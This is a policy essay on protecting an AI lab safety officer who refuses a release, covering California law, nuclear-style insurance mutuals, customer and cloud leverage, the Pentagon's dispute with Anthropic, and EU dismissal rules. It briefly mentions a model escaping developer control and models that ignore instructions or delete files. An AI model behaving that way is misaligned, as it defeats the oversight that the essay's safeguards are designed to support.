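The most worrying possibility for the officer is that the government sides with management. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 during a scandal, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues. That dispute was not about model safety, but directors who wanted to support a safety officer against a chief executive with friends in the White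 House might come under the same pressure.

### The refused release

On the first day of a suspension, an officer in California should write to the attorney general and every company director, and ask a court for temporary relief. A judge who acted quickly could restore the officer's pay, and perhaps the post, before the release. This is the best job protection in any current AI law, provided the officer had already put the warning in writing.

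The company could still release the model on time. The court's order would deal with retaliation, and overriding the safety officer's refusal is not necessarily retaliation against the officer. The attorney general could try to stop the release under California's general law against unlawful business practices, but would have to identify something unlawful about it. SB 53 doesn't require the company to obey its safety officer unless the company's own framework does.

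The officer could also alert the European Commission, which might demand the test records and ask the company to keep the model out of Europe. But two weeks would give the Commission very little time to assess a technical warning from an employee the company had just suspended. An American administration that shared the officer's fears could act faster, as one did when it revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, but the officer could not force it to.

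During the first month, the Commission could examine the model and California could begin an investigation. If the Commission found a serious risk, it could have the model withdrawn from the European market. Management might then withdraw the model everywhere to avoid further trouble, or keep selling it in the United States.

By the end of the year, the company might owe California $1 million. The court order might have kept the officer employed throughout, since temporary relief can last until a court or agency has decided the case. But the order would not stop the company from disciplining the officer for unrelated conduct, and management would have had a year to look for such conduct. If the officer left, the company could choose a successor without asking any regulator.

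## Insurers

An insurer can set conditions for a lab by contract, without the statute a regulator would need. It could, for instance, refuse to cover any model that the lab released over the safety officer's objection. Insurers have had this kind of influence over American nuclear power plants, though with a lot of help from the government. They have much less influence over AI labs, which can't buy enough cover to depend on it.

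### How an insurer can make a company safer

Insurance by itself tends to make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

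An insurer can inspect a company, charge more for riskier conduct and refuse cover unless the company follows certain safety practices. After an accident, it can refuse to pay if the company broke the policy's terms. Some insurers have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But Trout notes that others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information.

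The company must need the cover, or it can ignore the insurer's conditions. The insurer must also be able to estimate losses and check what the company does. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million insured loss from 2% to 1%. The measure saves the insurer an average of $5 million a year, so a $3 million discount on the premium would leave both sides better off. An insurer that didn't know whether the original chance was 0.1% or 10% couldn't work out what discount to offer.

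### How nuclear operators insure one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of how the accident changed the industry, reports that officials thought each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards, the utilities understood that one badly run plant could ruin them all.

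The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president reveals the grades to the 26 utility chief executives at a private meeting, where anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain why. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but as of 2011 no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

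Plants with better grades also pay lower insurance premiums. Their insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities, which covers damage to plants, decontamination and interruptions to power production. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equally good oversight. No utility had ever left, and the oil spill commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover if one did.

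NEIL has unusual power because utilities have almost no other insurer to turn to. A ratings agency quoted by Captive International (2019) said that it "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage in the US". If NEIL runs short of money, it can also demand up to ten times a member's annual premium, though as of 2019 it had never done so. A utility that paid $5 million a year could therefore owe another $50 million because of another member's accident, so each utility has a good reason to care how the others run their plants. NEIL aims to have enough money to pay for two of the largest losses it covers, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

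INPO supplies information that an ordinary insurer would struggle to get. In 2010 it had about 400 employees, including about 60 on long-term loan from utilities, and matched the industry's salaries. Because the utilities fund INPO, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether it can be impartial.

NEIL's membership rule lets it require utilities to submit to a body that judges their safety decisions, so NEIL does not have to judge every decision itself. An AI insurer could similarly require a lab to keep a safety officer with the power to stop releases, and to report within a day if it overrides or dismisses that officer.

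### The shutdown at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, is the best-documented case of this pressure changing a plant's management. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. Austin, an executive at the utility, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator (Austin 1988).

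INPO found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it put the plant in its lowest category. In late 1986 the company brought in six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw serious misconduct and tried unsuccessfully to tell management, so they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. One witness later described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

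Pate complained in his letter that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters "appears to have been held accountable". He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the NRC and the plant's co-owners. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's criticism was so harsh that several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The company also put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear program in charge of the site.

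The insurer's contribution is harder to judge. NEIL had required access to INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover, and in November 1984 the utility told INPO to send them. NEIL should therefore have known about the problems for more than two years before the shutdown. Pate's letter mentions no threat to withdraw cover, and the plant kept running until the regulator stopped it. Peach Bottom is good evidence that expert inspectors and a regulator can together bring down a utility's management, but weak evidence that an insurer can.

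INPO has also had some success with less publicity. Its chief executive, Jim Ellis, testified in 2010 that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they fixed particular safety problems (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). Delaying a plant's start is very similar to delaying a model release. But this is INPO's own account, and it doesn't show whether the companies were worried about their insurance, the regulator or their reputations.

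### The Price-Anderson Act

NEIL mainly protects utilities against damage to their own property. The government designed a separate system to pay for harm to the public. When utilities began to consider nuclear power in the 1950s, a single accident could have cost more than any insurer was willing to pay. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what operators would owe and make sure victims could get some money.

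The system has two main layers. Each operator buys liability insurance from a pool of private insurers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that the pool, American Nuclear Insurers, spreads the risk so that no single insurer takes on too much. If that money runs out, the operators of all the large reactors pay "deferred premiums", which they owe only after an accident. If 90 reactors each owed a maximum of $150 million (illustrative figures), this second layer would provide up to $13.5 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at roughly the total of the two layers, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further losses.

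The state is involved in nearly every step of nuclear insurance. NRC's *Part 140—Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* sets rules for the insurance operators must have, their guarantees to pay deferred premiums, and the NRC's own guarantee. Federal regulations in the eCFR include the wording of the insurers' master policy. STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (2007) shows that operators must also file their property policies with the NRC, which lets the regulator see each plant's cover.

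A nuclear insurer is only partly a private backer, because the companies it deals with need a federal licence to operate and a law caps the losses it has to consider. The cap makes those losses easier to insure, but it also gives operators and insurers less financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

### The shrinking cover for AI

AI insurance has none of this structure yet. The largest labs have ordinary policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The report gives no dollar figure for this coverage. Insurers who specialize in AI think the biggest companies' legal liabilities could reach tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

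Most existing cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes harm from AI. Aon, an insurance broker, puts more than 90% of insured AI risks in this category. Silent cover might pay for an accident, but an insurer that never considered AI when it wrote the policy is unlikely to have inspected the model.

Insurers are now removing this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that the broadest of these excludes bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion that applies to the development of AI as well as its use. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general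 liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

Insurers that file exclusions may not use them. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. Marsh, the largest broker, has threatened to send clients elsewhere if insurers impose them. Exclusions don't help a safety officer, because an insurer that has excluded AI losses has no financial reason to care whether a model is dangerous.

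Specialist insurers have more reason to examine a developer's models. Before they agree to a policy, they often run simulations to see how likely a model is to make mistakes, which amounts to an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, and Testudo both have links to the Lloyd's of London insurance market. But Bloomberg Law describes narrow policies, including some that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose owners can't explain them. Anthropic says developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so the second exclusion could remove most of what a lab would want to insure.

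The limits are also low. Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said the largest labs would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he benefits if people think there is a shortage. But Anthropic also warns in its registration statement that a catastrophe may exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

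### Why a rich lab could do without

The available insurance cover is very small compared with what Anthropic raised in its November 2026 share offering. The offering brought in $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). About $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock.

| Amount of cover | Size | Share of Anthropic's $79.4 billion |
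|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models | $50 million | 0.06% |
| Single-company loss that an Aon executive thinks insurers could absorb | $500 million | 0.6% |
| Trout's estimate of the most that any company can insure commercially | $20 billion | 25% |

Anthropic could replace the Munich Re policy's $50 million of cover about 1,600 times with the proceeds of the offering. It has other uses for the money, but losing the policy would hardly affect its plans. OpenAI has had more trouble raising money, but even $1 billion would replace the cover 20 times.

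Labs do have other reasons to want insurance. Trout says that business customers practically require AI developers to have general liability and cyber policies. A policy can also reassure investors, because it shows that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to cover it. A threat to cancel a lab's ordinary insurance might therefore worry management more than a threat to cancel its small AI policy. But ordinary insurers rarely know much about the models, and a lab could look for another insurer with easier terms.

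### Compulsory insurance and an AI mutual

Trout proposes a law requiring only the few largest labs to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He wants a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, so that labs could not shop around for a careless one. He would also forbid a lab to meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it alone owns, because the lab would still bear its own losses.

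*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also recommends a mutual modelled on NEIL, with help from established insurers. The mutual would raise more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The price of the bonds might show how great investors think the danger is. If the price fell sharply on news of a safety officer's suspension, directors would have a warning within hours that did not come from management.

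A mutual would fit AI less well than nuclear power. Utilities could help a struggling plant without losing many customers to it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly. If a mutual delayed an Anthropic release, OpenAI would share the safety benefit but might also win Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's chief executive could then dismiss a justified objection as sabotage by a rival. The oil spill commission expected trade secrets and competition law to cause similar trouble in the oil industry. Independent inspectors would help if they reported to the mutual and not to its members.

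Spreading losses among so few companies would also be difficult. If four labs shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe $5 billion. This would give them a strong reason to watch one another, but if one lab could not pay, the others would have to cover its share.

### What insurers don't pay for

Even a well-designed insurer cares mainly about losses it might have to pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, courts would make the company pay for a fifth of that harm, and the company has a $50 million policy.

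| Who bears the loss | Loss if it happens | Average cost of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including the company and its insurer | $10 billion | $100 million |
| The company and its insurer | $2 billion | $20 million |
| The insurer alone | $50 million | $500,000 |

The insurer would bear only 0.5% of the expected harm. It might reasonably charge a small premium and let the release go ahead, even though the release would leave society worse off unless its benefits exceeded $100 million.

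Changing liability law would narrow this gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favours strict liability for certain catastrophes, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Insurers could then concentrate on how dangerous the model is instead of the company's chances in court. In the earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout made a related proposal, based on the liability system for nuclear power, that developers should be strictly and exclusively liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, up to a limit.

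Stricter liability would still not make the worst outcomes insurable, because nobody could collect on a policy after human extinction. Trout accepts this, but argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction if the two have similar causes. This is plausible for a model that escapes its developer's control, since the same safeguards might stop both small and large escapes. The argument is less helpful now, because existing policies almost certainly exclude many of the relevant disasters, including warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

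Insurers also have very little history to learn from. Aon's Kevin Kalinich worries most about one widely used model failing and producing thousands of claims at once. Insurers normally rely on accidents happening separately, so that premiums from customers who have no accidents pay for the claims of those who do.

### The directors' own insurance

An insurer might have more influence over the people who run a lab than over the lab itself. Directors-and-officers insurance protects a company's executives and board members from personal liability. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the White House accord. A director who isn't worried about the company losing $50 million might still worry about losing his own house.

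The safety officer's written refusal could be this kind of report. But management might then discourage the officer from writing anything down, which would make the models less safe. A rich company can also reimburse its directors for many legal costs without insurance. A better policy would reward directors who passed on the officer's warning and investigated it, and deny cover only to those who ignored it.

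### The refused release

Under an ordinary policy, the insurer would do nothing on the first day of the refused-release case, because it would probably not know that the chief executive had suspended the officer. A one-year policy would have about a 4% chance of coming up for renewal in the 14 days before release, if the dispute began at a random time. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* notes that insurers also tend to add new exclusions at renewal.

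A condition in the policy could take effect much faster. The contract could end cover for a model as soon as the company released it despite the officer's refusal, and require the company to tell the insurer about the override within 24 hours. The insurer would not have to decide who was right. It could offer to restore the cover if its own evaluators cleared the model.

Management would probably release the model anyway. If it expected a 5% chance of a claim that used up the full $50 million of cover, losing that cover would cost it $2.5 million on average, compared with perhaps $500 million of revenue from the release. Threatening the directors' own insurance might persuade a few of them to ask for a delay. A legal ban on releasing models without catastrophe insurance would be far more effective, because the insurer could stop the release by refusing cover, but regulators would have to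 enforce the ban.

The insurer could investigate during the following month and raise the premium if the officer had been right. It could not order the company to reinstate the officer, but at renewal it could make reinstatement a condition of cover. The company could then switch insurers or pay for its own accidents.

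## Major customers and cloud partners

Customers can withhold far more money than insurers can. If enough of them threatened to leave unless the chief executive respected a safety officer's refusal, he would have to take the threat seriously. But most customers want the new model soon, and they would usually hear about the refusal from the company trying to sell them the model.

| Buyer | What it can withhold | What it can learn about safety | What it wants when a release is delayed |
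|---|---|---|---|
| A business that uses the models | Its spending | What the lab publishes, plus its own tests of released models | The new model, or a rival's |
| A cloud company that also invests in the lab | A sales channel, computing power and further investment | Mostly commercial information | Sales and a higher share price, unless its own models gain from the delay |
| A government | Contracts, and permission to sell to its other suppliers | Whatever it can test or demand | It depends on the agency |

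### Why a business would switch instead of backing the officer

No single customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together supplied about 25%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue was $33.2 billion, so those five spent an average of about $1.7 billion each, enough that a chief executive would listen to any of them. Most other customers are far smaller, and only about 250 were worth $10 million or more over a year.

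Customers can act quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than it sold in the second quarter.

A customer that spends $1 million a year provides about 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue, so its threat to leave wouldn't change management's decision. To back the officer, it would also have to pay to study a technical dispute, while everyone else shared the benefit of a safer release. Switching to another lab is much easier and protects the customer from a model it distrusts, but it doesn't stop the release or help the officer.

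Customers react to a model's quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI. A chief executive could reasonably cite this as an argument against delay.

A short delay seems much less costly, though. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) notes that the company disabled both models for every customer until 30 June. Anthropic still had sales of $11.6 billion that quarter. This is only rough evidence about a refused release, because customers could blame the government for those 18 days and few could have come to depend on such new models. But it suggests that most customers would wait two weeks.

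### What the cloud companies could withhold

Anthropic calls Amazon, Google and Microsoft "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Businesses can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

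A cloud company could help most by refusing to list the disputed model. It could do this within days, and customers could keep using the older models. If all three cloud companies refused, Anthropic couldn't sell the model through the channel that brings in nearly half its revenue, although some customers would buy it directly.

Cutting off computing power would do more damage but make less sense, because it would also interrupt models that nobody had objected to. It might also be slow. SpaceX's prospectus describes a contract to supply Anthropic that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The companies have since enlarged that deal, so the notice period may have changed.

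The cloud companies could also lose a lot of money by opposing management. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must buy at least $276.2 billion of computing from the three companies, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the capacity is delivered, so a supplier that withheld it would lose the income. Amazon also has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price would reduce the value of that stake by about $1.8 billion.

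Google and Amazon also sell their own models, so a delay at Anthropic could bring them customers. This gives them a reason to support a refusal but makes their support suspect. Anthropic's ties to the cloud companies have already attracted antitrust scrutiny, and a cloud company that refused to list a competitor's best model would need convincing evidence that safety was the reason.

Cloud partners might not have the evidence to judge whether a safety officer was correct. Anthropic warns that the cloud companies can see its "pricing and commercial terms", but these would tell them little about a failed safety test. They would need a right to the test results.

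These computing contracts also put pressure on management. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $1.4 billion over the two weeks before a release. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before its share offering, so a chief executive could hardly claim that delaying one model would bankrupt the company.

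Comparable figures for OpenAI are harder to get. It submitted its listing papers confidentially, and AllMind noted in September that none of its financial statements were public. Microsoft has influence at OpenAI, since its job offers to staff helped defeat the nonprofit's board in 2023.

### Shares without votes

Anthropic's strategic partners can't pressure it by voting for directors, because they mostly hold Class N shares, which are financially equivalent to the public's shares but carry almost no votes. Google and Amazon are among the holders, according to thezvi.

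According to Anthropic's registration statement, Class N shares generally become voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore can't convert its own shares to vote in a dispute. Converting them would achieve little anyway, because the co-founders would still control the general vote.

The financing agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each company can waive its own cap, so the caps offer little protection against a partner that wants a bigger stake, and the partners' lack of votes is a better safeguard.

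The cloud companies can't elect directors who would reinstate a safety officer, but they also can't remove directors who blocked a profitable release.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Governments can pressure an AI company both as customers and through the law. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used both kinds of pressure against Anthropic because the company would not give up two limits on military use.

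The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special government policy, and that September it asked for permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a later court petition that it dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, less than two days of the company's 2026 revenue.

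Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the appeals court's opinion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the department's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

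President Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth's designation went further than cancelling a contract by requiring military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* says the government had historically reserved the label for foreign adversaries.

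The Pentagon mainly argued that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses a tool it has bought. Officials also feared that a refusal during active operations could cost lives. Claude had already refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

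Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about what the company had forbidden. Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was an inappropriate use, according to My Big Plunge's *Trump Administration Suffers Major Defeat in Anthropic AI Case*. The company did not oppose military work in general. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described much broader limits, telling CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

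The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. That use weakens the claim that Claude was too unreliable to use, though the department may have had no quick replacement during the war.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
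|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the first designation "illegal and baseless". Her strongest evidence was a memorandum in which the department attributed Anthropic's higher risk level to the company's dealings with the press. Trump and Hegseth had also publicly linked the designation to what the company said.

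ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) confirms that the appeals court upheld the second designation. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same label.

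The courts could reach different results because the laws differ, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. The refused contract term clearly started the dispute, but the memorandum strongly suggests that criticism contributed to the severity of the response.

Both rulings stood in late November. An injunction blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal the California ruling. In the Washington case, Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's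 Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why the Pentagon behaved differently from the Navy

Anthropic's management kept its limits at a real commercial cost, which is good evidence that it will sometimes put safety before a customer. But the safety officer needs backing when management wants to go ahead, and a customer like the Pentagon would then probably side with management. The chief executive could also cite the designation as proof that refusing the government can harm the company.

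The Navy had good reason to want a strict safety authority, since it operated the reactors it bought and would have suffered much of the harm from an accident. The Pentagon also operates what it buys, and its fear of a system that fails in combat is a safety concern. But much of the harm that Anthropic's limits were meant to prevent would fall on other people, such as Americans under surveillance or civilians whom an autonomous weapon mistook for soldiers. The Pentagon could also turn to another AI supplier, whereas the Navy had few alternatives to the reactors it had helped develop.

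### Writing the officer into a contract

Anthropic's Pentagon contract included safety limits that Anthropic imposed on its customer. A safety officer would need the reverse, a term that lets customers penalize the lab for overriding the officer's refusal.

Anthropic's sales strategy gives large customers an opportunity to back its safety officer. Kahn reports that the company is trying to move businesses into multi-year deals that they can't cancel, with a minimum spend in return for lower prices. A large customer could agree on condition that Anthropic tells it within 24 hours whenever management overrides the safety officer, and that it could then leave without paying the rest of its committed spend.

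Suppose 50 customers had such a term, each with $200 million left to pay. An override would put $10 billion at risk. If the release would earn $500 million, management would break even if customers cancelled 5% of the $10 billion.

A customer's threat to cancel would be believable because leaving could be profitable. Prices for AI models tend to fall, so a customer locked into an old price might welcome an excuse to renegotiate. But the same incentive might lead customers to cancel over a justified override. The lab would probably demand a narrower term, such as a pause in payments until outside evaluators had examined the model.

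Governments could require something similar of their suppliers. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers. The bill would at least give the Pentagon better information. But the department has just excluded a supplier for being too restrictive, so it seems unlikely to ask for an officer with the power to refuse.

### The refused release

Customers would probably not know about the dispute on the first day. The officer would take a serious risk by telling them, because the whistleblower protection in California's AI law doesn't mention customers. Unless a contract required the company to notify them, customers would have to wait for a leak or a public statement.

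If the news did get out, a large customer could promise not to use the model until somebody independent had reviewed the officer's evidence. This would cost the customer much less than leaving. Suppose the release would earn $500 million, with sales divided like Anthropic's revenue. A boycott by the five largest customers would remove about $125 million, and a refusal by all three cloud companies to list the model would remove at most $240 million. These sales probably overlap. Management would still have a financial reason to release the model, though a smaller one.

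The customers' response would depend on the danger. If the officer had found that the model ignored instructions or deleted files, customers would have a strong interest in waiting, because they would suffer the damage themselves. If the officer feared that the model could help a stranger build a biological weapon, most customers would see only a delay to a useful product.

During the following month, businesses could test the released model and stop using it if it behaved badly, but by then the people the officer wanted to protect would already be exposed. None of these customers could order the company to reinstate the officer, although a customer negotiating a large new contract could ask for it. A year later, most would choose between labs on price and performance, and few would remember who had objected to the model.

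## Giving one officer two backers

Most of the possible backers can't order a lab to reinstate its safety officer. But European law already limits companies' power to dismiss their data protection officers and banks' power to dismiss their heads of risk. Neither officer has the safety officer's proposed power to block a product, but a lab could copy the rules that protect them from dismissal. It could also add the naval rule that two separate bodies must agree to a dismissal.

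### Officers whom European law already protects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organizations to have a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal information. Under Article 38(3), the company may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer "for performing his tasks". The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

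The word "for" leaves a large gap in the ban, because a company may still dismiss the officer for an unrelated reason, such as a reorganization. An officer who suspected a pretext would have to dispute the company's motives in court. Fajgielski, a legal scholar, finds the ban's wording so general that its scope is in doubt.

German law closes most of this gap. A company that is legally required to have a data protection officer can dismiss the officer only for just cause, meaning something serious enough to justify ending the job without notice. The protection continues for a year after the officer leaves the role.

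The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer with ordinary notice, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* explains. A German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether national law could protect the officer more strongly than the GDPR does. The EU court said it could, provided that the extra protection did not undermine the GDPR's aims. A company must still be able to dismiss an officer who is no longer qualified or no longer does the job, according to the law firm Wiggin. Germany's Federal Labour Court then followed the ruling, according to another law firm, Bird & Bird. The officer, dismissed in 2018, waited about four years for an answer.

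The EU court again allowed the stricter German rule in its X-FAB judgment of February 2023 (published by the European trade union confederation, ETUC, 2023). The employer had removed its officer because he also chaired the works council, which represents employees, and it saw this as a conflict of interest (L&E Global, *Germany*). The EU court explained that a conflict exists if the officer's other duties include deciding why and how the company uses personal data. That June, the Federal Labour Court found the two posts incompatible, so he lost the officer's role despite the strict German protection. A similar rule at an AI lab would probably exclude a safety officer who also led model research, because they would be judging their own work.

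Under Article 76 of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board "in its supervisory function". In Germany this is a separate supervisory board, and in countries where banks have a single board, it is that board when it oversees the executives. The head of risk can also go directly to the board in this role.

When a German data protection officer is dismissed, a court decides only afterwards whether the reason was good enough. A bank's chief executive has to persuade the supervisory directors before removing the head of risk, but doesn't have to prove misconduct. The banking rule would be much more useful to a safety officer with two weeks left before a release. Its weakness is that only one body has to agree, and the bank's shareholders usually elect most of that body's members.

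### Whether these protections work

The German cases show that courts enforce the data protection rule, at least for officers willing to sue. We can't tell from them how many other officers accepted a payment and left quietly, or avoided a dispute by approving something they should have questioned.

The evidence from banking is better, but it concerns strong risk departments more than protection from dismissal. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American banks on how strong and independent their risk management was. The score included whether a bank had a chief risk officer and how much it paid that officer relative to the chief executive. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. But cautious banks may simply have been more willing to hire powerful risk officers.

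The EU rule is meant to prevent what happened at MF Global, an American broker the rule didn't cover. Its chief risk officer, Michael Roseman, warned the board in 2010 about the firm's growing bets on European government debt. The firm replaced him early in 2011 and went bankrupt that October, partly because of those bets. A veto over his removal might not have saved the firm, since its directors had heard the warnings and let the bets continue. A consent requirement does little to protect an officer if the people who must consent already agree with the chief executive, which is a good reason to require a second body's consent.

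### Six clauses for a lab

Suppose a lab has an ordinary board and a separate panel of five outsiders, none of whom sits on the board or owns shares in the lab. A state attorney general approves the first five, and the panel then chooses its own successors. The following clauses would make the board and the panel the officer's two backers.

To appoint the officer, the panel would shortlist three technically qualified people, and the board would choose one. The chief executive could suggest names. Nobody on the list could hold another job at the lab, to avoid the conflict of interest at issue in X-FAB.

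The officer would serve a single five-year term and could not be reappointed, so they would not need to please anyone to keep the job. The director of Naval Reactors serves eight years, but AI changes faster than submarine reactors do, and an officer's technical knowledge might be out of date before eight years were up. The lab would pay the officer in cash instead of shares, because otherwise each refusal could reduce the officer's wealth.

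Removing the officer would require separate majority votes by the board and the panel, after both had heard from the officer. Neither would have to prove misconduct. Suspending the officer, cutting their pay or moving them to another post would also count as removal, because the chief executive could otherwise use these measures to get around the rule.

The officer could speak to the board and the panel without any executive present, and call an emergency meeting of either within 24 hours.

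The officer's budget would be fixed for the whole term and would include a share of the lab's computing power, since money is of little use if no chips are free to run the tests. If the share were 2% and a model took $1 billion of computing power to train, the officer would get $20 million worth for testing it.

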